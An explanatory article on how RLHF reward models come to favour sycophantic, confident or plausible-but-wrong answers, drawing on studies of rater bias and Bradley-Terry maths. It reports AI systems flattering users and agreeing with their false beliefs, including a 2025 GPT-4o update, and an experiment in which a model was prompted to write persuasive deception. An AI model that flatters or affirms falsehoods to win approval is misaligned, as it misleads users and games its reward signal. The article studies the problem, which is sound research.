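# Why reward models trained on human preferences favour agreeable and plausible errors

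## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to reward an error?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, which is meant to predict how much people will like the answer. Chatbot developers use reward models because they cannot pay people to grade every answer a language model writes in training. Instead, they collect a limited number of human judgements, train a network on them, and use it to grade the rest. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it did much to turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. A known weakness is that a wrong answer can score higher than a right one if it sounds fluent or confident, or agrees with what the user already thinks.

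### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on comparisons between answers. To collect one, a developer samples two answers to a prompt from a language model and asks a person which is better. Sometimes the person also records how much better, but most developers discard that and keep only the choice, according to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The remaining record doesn't show whether the person was certain or nearly guessing.

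Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a large positive difference gives close to 100%. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.2. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that about 69% of people would pick A. Scores of 102.0 and 101.2 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. A reward of 2.0 is therefore not a grade on a fixed scale.

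The network is usually a pretrained language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. Training adjusts the network to make this loss small, on average over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

In the worked example, the loss is about 0.37 if the person chose A and about 1.17 if the person chose B. In the second case, training lowers A's score and raises B's, and with enough such labels B scores higher than A.

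This loss depends only on two scores and which answer a person picked, so it has no term for truth. If people mostly pick true answers, the network can lower its loss by learning to tell true from false, as far as its pretraining allows. If the answers they pick also tend to be longer or more agreeable, learning those features lowers the loss too, and they are often easier to detect than truth.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, as a standard reward model does. Developers train it on labels that mark individual steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. They use it mainly for mathematics and other long reasoning, where the final answer depends on many small steps being right.

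An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare answers, often with a written rubric. Accuracy is one of six factors listed in the judging prompt of the chat benchmark MT-Bench, along with helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail.

### What developers do with the score

The policy is the model that writes the answers. The simplest way to use a reward model on it is best-of-N selection, which draws N answers to a prompt, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest reward. This does not change the policy. With N = 1 the reward has no influence, and as N grows the returned answer comes from further into the upper tail of the score distribution.

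The other way is to train the policy with reinforcement learning, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy then maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the original one, and β sets the optimisation pressure. A large β means a weak penalty. The penalty is there because a reward model has seen only a finite set of answers. As the policy changes, the network has to extrapolate to text less and less like its training data, a problem that Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, trace to the sheer number of possible answers.

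This objective has an exact solution, which is the starting point of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). The best policy gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The odds between any two answers therefore change by a factor of e^(β × gap). For the gap of 0.8 above, that factor is about 2.2 when β is 1 and about 55 when β is 5. The factor is the same whether the higher-scoring answer is right or wrong, though real training only approximates this optimum.

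### Four faults with overlapping names

Research on reward models uses overlapping terms for four different faults, and fixing one may not fix the others. An invented question helps separate them. A hiker writes, "I'm cooking penne at the Varnholt hut, 2,400 metres up. Water boils hotter at altitude, doesn't it? How hot will it get?" The boiling point actually falls by roughly 1 °C for every 300 metres, so a good short answer is "Cooler, not hotter: about 92 °C." Here are four other candidate answers.

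| Candidate answer | What is in it | Fault, if the reward model scores it above the short correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it boils hotter up there, at about 108 °C." | Agreement with the hiker's false belief | Sycophancy |
| "Cooler. You lose 1 °C per 300 metres, and 2,400 ÷ 300 is 6, so 94 °C." | A correction, then a slip in the division | Positivity bias |
| "What a brilliant thing to ask! Cooler, not hotter: about 92 °C. Enjoy every minute!" | The right answer, with gushing | Liking for a positive tone |
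| "Cooler: about 92 °C. The hut lends guests a pressure cooker, which gets water past 100 °C." | A claim about one small hut that the network knows nothing of | Reward hallucination |

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising users when they should be corrected, and a reward model rewards it by scoring such answers above the correction. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false view conveyed in the prompt, and they exclude mistakes that would happen without it. This suggests testing the reward model by deleting the hiker's remark about altitude and scoring the answers again. If 108 °C still scores higher than 92 °C, the reward model is wrong about the physics regardless of the hiker's opinion.

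Positivity bias is a tendency to give credit, which makes wrong or uncheckable answers score too high whatever the user believes. The botched division is a plausible error because it reads well enough that a grader who does not redo the calculation will accept it. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tendency in graders of single steps and calls it "overcredit bias". The benchmark paper *PRMBench* (2025) had already reported that such graders often favour positive scores.

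A preference for a positive tone concerns only wording. The gushing answer wastes the hiker's time but would not mislead anyone about boiling water. Studies do not always distinguish this preference from sycophancy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates sycophancy with an answer that congratulates the user for asking about exercise and then correctly says that exercise is healthy. Its test questions express opinions on matters such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical technique. A reward model that favours flattering replies to such questions has a fault, but the result is weak evidence that it also favours false statements of fact.

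Reward hallucination is an unfounded score for a claim whose truth the reward model lacks the information to determine. A standard reward model has to return a number for every input, so it cannot return "don't know". If mentioning the pressure cooker raises the score, the increase is unfounded even if the hut turns out to own one. The score can be too high or too low. When such scores are usually too high, reward hallucination overlaps with positivity bias.

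### Errors of the policy and errors of the grader

The policy makes an error when it writes "108 °C", and the reward model makes a separate error when it scores "108 °C" above "92 °C". Either can happen without the other. A reward model that ranks 108 °C last is grading correctly, however often the policy writes it, and one that would rank it first does no harm as long as the policy never produces that answer. In the pressure cooker example, the policy may have made up the appliance, but the reward model's error was giving credit for it.

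What counts as a reward model's error also depends on the standard. Suppose six out of ten people had picked 108 °C. A reward model that scores it higher has correctly predicted its graders' preference, even though the answer is wrong. For rewards that are supposed to track correctness, such as unit tests or a proof checker, Shapira and colleagues treat a bias toward wrong answers as a failure of specification. For a reward learned from preferences, they treat a systematic bias as a "statistical footprint" of the feedback. The hiker gets bad cooking advice in both cases, so it makes sense to call the outcome an error and then ask whether it came from the labels, the learning, or information the network lacked.

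Some graders accept or reject answers or steps instead of ranking them. A false positive is a wrong answer or step that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong ones it accepts. A false negative is a right answer or step that it rejects. Agrawal and colleagues list an open process reward model, Qwen-PRM-7B, that accepts 95.4% of correct steps but rejects only 30.7% of incorrect ones, so its false-negative rate is under 5% and its false-positive rate is 69%. Overall accuracy can hide such a high false-positive rate. In PRM800K, a common training set for process reward models, 73% of the steps are correct, and on a test with that mix the same two rates would give 78% accuracy.

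The two kinds of mistake also have different effects, as Agrawal and colleagues prove for best-of-N selection with an accept-or-reject grader. If the grader makes only false negatives, the chance of ending up with a right answer still approaches 100% as N grows, though it takes more draws. If it makes only false positives, the chance approaches p / (p + (1 − p)α), where p is the share of the policy's answers that are right and α is the false-positive rate. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.69, the ceiling is 59%. A Bradley-Terry score has no accept-or-reject threshold, so the nearest thing to a false positive is a wrong answer that outranks a right one.

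### Where the worry came from, and where these rewards are still in use

The concern predates most of the measurements. Researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* warned that training on human approval could produce "sycophants", models that pursue approval itself, including by telling people what they want to hear. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's stated view back to them. The public saw an example in April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

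OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of that episode, suggests that preference rewards are one signal among several in current training. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The faulty update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

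Other laboratories divide the work by type of task. They check mathematics and code automatically, because a program can compare the result with a known solution or run the tests. For open-ended tasks, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), recent work has turned to rubrics applied by an LLM judge, which makes the results depend heavily on that judge. Human comparisons are still used too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data alongside reinforcement learning data for the later stages of training. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes its verdict as text. Nvidia trained it to match human rankings and helpfulness scores, using data that came partly from votes on the chatbot-comparison site LMArena.

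*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) gives the most explicit recent recipe. Nvidia used both kinds of reward in the same training stage, sending each sample either to an automatic verifier or to a reward model. For the larger model, Super, it then trained a separate "alignment teacher", primarily with RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. The final model learned from this teacher on 20% of prompts in one stage and 30% in the next.

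*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped the conventional score-only reward model. Rules and test cases check the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the policy itself acts as a generative grader, guided by rubrics and trained with reinforcement learning to judge better. This approach still uses some human labels, which the report describes as "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

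## Do people who compare answers prefer convincing errors?

The oldest explanation for these faults is that they come from the labels. If the people who compare answers often pick convincing mistakes, a better network would only copy their choices more faithfully. Experiments support part of this explanation. People sometimes pick convincing errors, more often when they cannot check the facts, and they miss more mistakes in confident prose. But their general preference for agreement is small, and much of it is for answers that were right to agree.

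### What made people choose an answer

The founding study is by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Part of it asks which properties of an answer predict that people will choose it. The team, mostly at Anthropic, took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public set of crowdworkers' choices between chatbot answers. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, better supported by references, or closer to the beliefs that the user had stated or implied. The team then fitted this formula to the human choices:

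P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the two are alike. Each α is the weight of that feature. Since σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, this is in effect a small reward model with 23 inputs. On comparisons not used to fit it, it predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time.

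Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of which answer people chose in every version of the analysis, although an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions. Each feature had only a small effect by itself. The largest raised an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to roughly 56% when the two answers were otherwise equal. Truthfulness also raised the chance, so the raters in this dataset rewarded both agreement and truth. Rewarding agreement does harm only when the user is wrong.

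The regression cannot show what happens then. Its belief feature records whether an answer agreed with the user, but not whether the user was right, and its truthfulness feature is only GPT-4's judgement. Users are often right, so an answer that agrees with them is more likely to be true. Where GPT-4 missed a difference in accuracy, the regression may have attributed some of the preference for accurate answers to agreement.

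### A test with users who are wrong

In a second experiment in the same paper, the user is always meant to be wrong. Sharma and colleagues compiled 266 misconceptions. About 75 came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular falsehoods, and about 50 from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast that debunks diet and health claims. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the team checked those with web searches. The team sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability that Anthropic's model Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest group includes "vaccines are dangerous", and the hardest includes "the sun is yellow when viewed from space".

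In each test a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. There were three kinds of reply:

- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", with nothing added
- an explained correction, which is a paragraph on why the user is wrong
- a sycophantic answer, which is a paragraph arguing that the user is right.

To produce the sycophantic answers, the team told a model trained only to be helpful, with no training to avoid harm, to write subtle and persuasive deception. For each misconception, the team generated 4,096 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The paper describes no such selection for the explained corrections, so the comparison was between a heavily selected false answer and an ordinary correction.

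Five crowdworkers then compared each explained correction with its paired sycophantic answer, for 1,330 choices in all. They saw the user's message and both replies, and chose the better one. The team told them not to look anything up because it wanted to imitate a future in which models have more knowledge than the people supervising them.

The crowdworkers usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The paper shows this trend in a chart without giving the rates. Where people recognise the truth, a developer can improve a reward model by buying more labels, but on the hard items, more labels from the same kind of rater would repeat the same mistakes.

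The team used the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 to score the same kinds of answer. It scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The sycophantic answer usually scored below the explained correction, but it scored higher for 45% of the misconceptions in the hardest group.

The 95% figure is the less informative of the two. A one-line correction gives the user almost no information, so a grader that favours informative answers would rank it below a full paragraph regardless of which was right. The crowdworkers also never judged the bare corrections, so the experiment cannot show whether the reward model learned this preference from human judgments or developed it independently.

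The 45% figure comes from a fairer test, which compares two full paragraphs, but the hardest group has only 33 misconceptions, so 45% is about 15 of them. Sharma and colleagues warn that some of their misconceptions may be true. Any that are would tend to be in the hardest group, because the researchers sorted the statements by how plausible Claude 2 found them. One of the 33 is "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which a careful doctor might well accept in part. The true rate of preferring an outright falsehood could therefore be somewhat lower than 45%.

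### Confident wording hides mistakes

Agreement is only one way for an error to convince. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident manner has the same effect. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to reply in a cautious and uncertain way, or to reply authoritatively, as if they knew the subject well. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the results and a different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, as an estimate of the true rates. The factual errors came out like this, with refusals to answer left out:

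| Wording | Answers that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most factual errors by the researchers' count and the fewest by the crowdworkers'. For every ten wrong answers the researchers found, the crowdworkers flagged nearly six when the wording was cautious and only about one when it was assertive. The cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which explains some of the difference in true error rates but not why crowdworkers thought them the least accurate. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

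The crowdworkers in this study had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and the median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent under three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read a prompt and two answers and check both for seven kinds of error. This time pressure may help explain why many of them seem to have judged the answers by tone.

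Raters can choose the better answer without listing its faults, so preference labels can be reliable even when error labels are not. In this study, however, the overall ratings were not much of a safeguard against factual errors. In an earlier round with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues found that refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this does not prove that people reward assertiveness itself, because good answers may simply come across as more assertive.

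A further check suggests that overall impressions also affect judgements of fact. The researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that belonged to a different prompt. This made the answer irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors in these answers. If a poor impression made them see errors that weren't there, they may well also miss real errors in answers that impress them.

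### How strong is the lean in ordinary preference data?

Both teams wrote or commissioned answers to provoke the effect, but a reward model learns from whatever pairs are in its training set. In those sets, polished deception is rare and most users are not repeating a misconception. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta audited three such datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). One was HH-RLHF again. Another was Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a prompt, get answers from two models and vote. The third was Community Alignment, in which recruited annotators from five countries choose among four answers.

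The audit starts from an objection that the regression left open, that agreeing with someone is only a fault if the person needed correcting. The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim, which left 41,783. An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, rated how well supported each claim was. It also rated how agreeable each answer was, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The gap in the table below is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

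| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF figure is close to the 56% from the earlier regression, although the regression held other features equal and the audit did not. The audit also shows that the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF was much stronger when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. This difference is hard to reconcile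 with a general wish to be flattered.

Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when the user's claim was moral or interpersonal and the judge called it invalid. This category covers one-sided verdicts on other people, and one of the paper's examples is a user who plans to wreck a negligent landlord's ratings from several accounts. Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer on invalid claims of this kind. The paper includes any subset with more than 100 comparisons, so individual results can be noisy. Whether a moral claim is invalid is also more debatable than whether a factual claim is wrong, such as the claim that water boils at a higher temperature at altitude.

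The evidence on plain factual mistakes is mixed. When users made invalid factual claims, American annotators in Community Alignment favoured the less challenging answer by 10.1 points, even though that dataset had the smallest overall lean towards such answers. This figure comes from 375 comparisons, which represent only about 125 original choices. In Chatbot Arena, voters slightly favoured the more challenging answer, by 3.5 points, when a user with an invalid claim seemed open to correction.

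Bhattacharjee and colleagues also directly counted cases of inappropriate agreement, where an answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Chosen answers had this fault more often than rejected ones by only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They take this as further evidence against the broad story.

These gaps look small partly because in more than 80% of comparisons both answers wrongly agreed or neither did. A reward model can learn little about this fault from such pairs. When exactly one answer wrongly agreed, the paper's counts show that people chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Raters who noticed the fault and cared about it should have chosen that answer far less than half the time. The audit found no strong preference for flattery, but raters were no better than chance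 at rejecting answers that wrongly agreed.

When exactly one of the two answers strongly challenged a valid claim, people chose that answer about 41% of the time in HH-RLHF, 26% in Chatbot Arena and 39% in Community Alignment. So these labels discourage correcting people who are right, but don't comparably discourage agreeing with people who are wrong. Users notice when a chatbot disputes something they know to be true, but a user with a false belief sees nothing wrong with an answer that shares it.

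These results depend on an LLM judge, which agreed with human labels on about 92% of test items. When two other models graded the same pairs, all three found a positive overall gap in every dataset, but they often disagreed about individual cases. Their agreement beyond chance on which answer was more agreeable was only 0.29 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect. Random grading mistakes pull rates like the 58% and 55% above towards 50%, so the real preference for wrongly agreeing answers could be stronger than measured. A bias shared by the graders could push the figures either way. The team also trained no model on these labels, so the audit cannot show how much this preference would affect a reward model's scores.

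In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) defined sycophancy more broadly, to include excessive validation of the user's self-image. They looked beyond false beliefs to requests for advice and support, where there is often no clear right answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the study also found slightly more of this validation in preferred answers than in rejected ones in four datasets.

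There is also evidence that most sycophancy in finished chatbots arises before they are trained on preference labels. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three families of open models at each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and sees no comparisons, every model had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

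This weakens the claim that preferences create sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about the labels themselves, because all three families trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. If preference data firmly favoured correction, training on it should have reduced sycophancy, but it did not do so consistently. Labels that favour wrongful agreement about half the time would leave sycophancy roughly unchanged.

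### Why raters might get it wrong

The simplest reason is that raters lack the time and means to check answers. A person comparing two answers about tax law or bacterial genetics can quickly see which is better organised, but would need half an hour and some expertise to see which is correct. Raters in the misconception experiment were not allowed to search. Those in the assertiveness experiment could check answers, but were paid at a rate that gave them little reason to do so, and they still missed most of the errors. Hosking and colleagues cite earlier research on crowdwork which found that annotators look for shortcuts, and an obvious one is to judge answers by their fluency and confidence.

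Raters' attention seems to matter as well as their knowledge. Hosking and colleagues had some people check an answer for specific errors before giving it an overall rating, while others rated it without this check. The ratings from people who had checked first were more closely related to the errors in almost every category. Raters therefore miss some errors because nobody asked them to look.

Another reason is politeness, since a rater may know that the user is wrong and still dislike the correction. Many preference tasks ask which answer is better or more helpful and leave the rater to weigh accuracy against tact, so a blunt, correct answer may lose to a kind, evasive one. This would fit the finding that Chatbot Arena voters lean most towards agreement on moral and interpersonal claims, where a correction is most likely to sound like a rebuke.

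This kind of error should be fairly easy to fix. A developer can tell raters that agreeing with a false claim is a serious fault and show them some examples. But such an instruction changes little when raters can't recognise the false claim, which is why the hard misconceptions are the more worrying part of the evidence.

Finally, raters may share the user's mistake. A misconception is something many people believe, so a randomly chosen crowdworker has a fair chance of believing it too. That rater will think the sycophantic answer is correct and can choose it for that reason, even if flattery doesn't sway them.

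Shared mistakes also undermine the usual remedy for unreliable raters, which is to take a majority vote among several of them. If five raters each independently have a 70% chance of choosing the true answer, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But if a false belief is so common that each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling more people's judgements as one way to improve a reward model. That should reduce careless errors, but it would make the judgements less accurate on any question that most raters get wrong.

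### Rating answers to one's own questions

The crowdworkers in the misconception experiment were not the users who held the misconceptions, and Sharma and colleagues expect that this made their judgements more reliable. If so, people may be worse at judging answers to their own prompts, because they hold any mistaken belief in the prompt themselves and any correction is aimed at them.

People may be less likely to prefer convincing errors when they judge answers to their own questions, because they often know the background better than a stranger does and have a reason to want the right answer. A programmer who is about to run the code, for example, will soon find out whether it works. The bias, if it exists, should be worst where the user never learns the truth.

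The conjecture matters because a lot of feedback, including Chatbot Arena votes and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks behind OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update, comes from people judging replies to their own messages. No one appears to have tested it directly. A direct test would show the same pairs of answers to people who wrote the prompt and hold the false belief, and to people who neither wrote it nor hold the belief, then compare how often each group chose the correction.

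The Meta audit offers tentative evidence that people's own stake in a claim affects their vote. In Chatbot Arena, where the voter is the user, the lean towards agreeable answers was larger when the user came across as defensive or as wanting validation. On contested claims, it was 18.8 points for these users and 6.0 for users who gave mixed signals. In Community Alignment, the pattern was reversed, with 6.2 points for the first group and 11.6 for the second. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts, models, instructions and raters' countries, any of which could explain the reversal.

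Other studies have asked people to rate their own conversations, without a comparison group of outsiders. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same chatbot. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

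Participants liked the accuracy-first version least. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.78 points below the ordinary version for respect, 0.64 below for satisfaction and 0.52 below for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary version already sided with users' stated views more than 70% of the time on standard tests. Naveed and Fain did not separate agreement from warmth, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner rather than its independence. The policy questions also had no right answer, so no participant had to choose between a comfortable falsehood and the truth.

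In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

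## How does a lean in the labels become a lean in the score?

The labels in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena lean slightly towards wrongful agreement. With enough labels like these, a reward model will score wrongful agreement higher. Shapira and colleagues calculate how much higher for an ideal learner, which has unlimited labels and can give each answer any score. Real reward models have neither advantage, and they learn some cues much more easily than others, so they can also pick up preferences that people don't have.

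### From a preference to a score gap

Take the hiker who thinks that water boils hotter at altitude. Suppose a share p of all raters would choose the agreeing answer, "108 °C", over the correct one, "92 °C". Let d be the score of 108 °C minus the score of 92 °C. The average Bradley-Terry loss on this pair, over many raters, is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)).

This is smallest when σ(d) = p, which means that the reward model predicts exactly the share of people who choose 108 °C. Solving for d gives

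d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the human preference. If 60% of people choose 108 °C, the gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

| Share of people choosing the agreeing answer | Score gap in its favour |
|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

Even a reward model that learns the gap of 0.41 perfectly scores 108 °C higher every time, though four in ten people would choose 92 °C. Best-of-N selection depends only on which score is higher, so it ignores this split.

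A reward model scores each answer on its own, so the same scores have to reproduce the log-odds of preference for every pair. This is possible only if, for any three answers, the log-odds of preferring A to C equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus the log-odds of preferring B to C. Preferences with this property fit the Bradley-Terry model.

What matters for sycophancy is the reward tilt, which is the average score of answers that agree with a user's false belief minus the average score of answers that correct it. Comparing two agreeing answers shows only which of them people like better. The tilt depends on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. Shapira and colleagues therefore summarise people's preferences with a mixed-pair bias statistic:

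B = the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs.

Here P is the probability that a person prefers the agreeing answer, and the average gives more weight to answers that the starting model writes more often. If preferences fit the model, the tilt is positive exactly when B is positive. The proof also shows that the two numbers are equal, because each log-odds is a difference between two scores, and the average of the differences is the difference between the averages.

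B is defined for each prompt and concerns its author's view. It can be positive both for a user who exaggerates a vaccine's risks and for one who denies that the vaccine has any. Balancing the two sides of a dispute in a dataset therefore does not protect against sycophancy.

As a rough estimate, if every mixed pair had the average rate found in the Meta audit of preference data, the score for wrongful agreement would rise by about 0.32 in HH-RLHF, 0.20 in Chatbot Arena and not at all in Community Alignment.

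### Many small wins against one heavy loss

Those estimates are rough because B averages log-odds, and the average win rate can point the other way. Suppose a user's mistake has one agreeing answer and ten equally common corrections. The agreeing answer beats nine of them 60% of the time. The tenth correction is unusually clear and well explained, and the agreeing answer beats it only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer's average win rate is (9 × 60% + 1%) / 10, or about 54%. But the average log-odds is

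B = (9 × 0.405 − 4.595) / 10 ≈ −0.09,

so the tilt favours correction even though agreement gets most of the votes.

The sign of B depends on how often the agreeing answer wins against the tenth correction. If it won 3% of the time instead of 1%, B would be slightly positive. Distinguishing 1% from 3% takes hundreds of labels on a single pair, and preference datasets usually have a handful at most.

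A tilt towards correction also offers limited protection, because the agreeing answer still outscores nine of the ten corrections. A developer who samples only two or three answers per prompt will usually miss the tenth correction, and without it the agreeing answer scores highest whenever it is sampled.

### Preferences that no set of scores can fit

Real preferences can run in a circle, which no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing answers and two corrections. One agreeing answer beats correction D 98% of the time, D beats correction C 94% of the time, and C beats the same agreeing answer 64% of the time. The labels in this case lean towards agreement (B is +0.316), but the best-fitting scores lean slightly towards correction (their tilt is −0.066).

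For preferences like these, the paper proves a weaker result. Let ε be the average difference between the true and predicted preference probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

tilt ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

With B = 0.41 and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the tilt is guaranteed to be positive if the predictions are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average. If the probabilities range from 1% to 99%, the limit drops to 0.4 points. The guarantee is useful when raters have a strong and consistent bias, but much less useful when the bias is weak.

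Preferences can be inconsistent with one another because they come from different people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Whether the rater knows any physics would be an example. They prove that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often and the data is unlimited, Bradley-Terry learning ranks answers by their average win rate against all the alternatives. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

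Under this rule, an agreeing answer can rise in the ranking by beating irrelevant or badly written answers as well as by beating corrections. Raters who know the facts get no extra weight, because the reward model has no record of who the raters were.

### What majority votes do to a lean

Developers often merge several raters' labels into a majority vote before training, which strengthens a lean in the labels. If five raters each choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the majority vote raises the ideal score gap from 0.41 to 0.77.

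Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained one reward model on majority labels and another on every individual label, using MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair. On pairs where the raters agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave the answer it scored higher a 79% chance of winning on average, and the model trained on individual labels gave 67%. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%.

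Both models were about as decisive on pairs that had divided the raters as on pairs where the raters agreed. Divided pairs made up 39% of the dataset. But most of the disagreements were about things like length, format or an ambiguous request, so the result may not carry over to raters who disagree about a fact.

### Cues that are easy to detect

Unlike the ideal learner, neural networks find some features of an answer harder to learn than others. In an experiment in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a small network could use either of two features to predict a label. One was easy to read off the input and had a predictivity (how closely it tracked the label) of 0.8. The other had a predictivity of 0.9 but depended on a combination of inputs that were uninformative individually. The network relied on the easier feature, even though it tracked the label less closely.

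*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports a similar result for networks that classify photographs of birds. The networks relied partly on the background, and became more accurate on birds in misleading surroundings when the researchers removed parts of the background or its colour. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for simplified networks: they learn such features faster and still depend on them after training has converged.

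Agreement is probably an easy cue. A network can detect it by comparing the answer with the user's message, but judging whether water boils at 92 °C takes a fact that appears in neither. This claim extrapolates from small networks and photographs. But reward models start from pretrained language models that already contain many facts, so they may detect a well-known truth just as easily as agreement.

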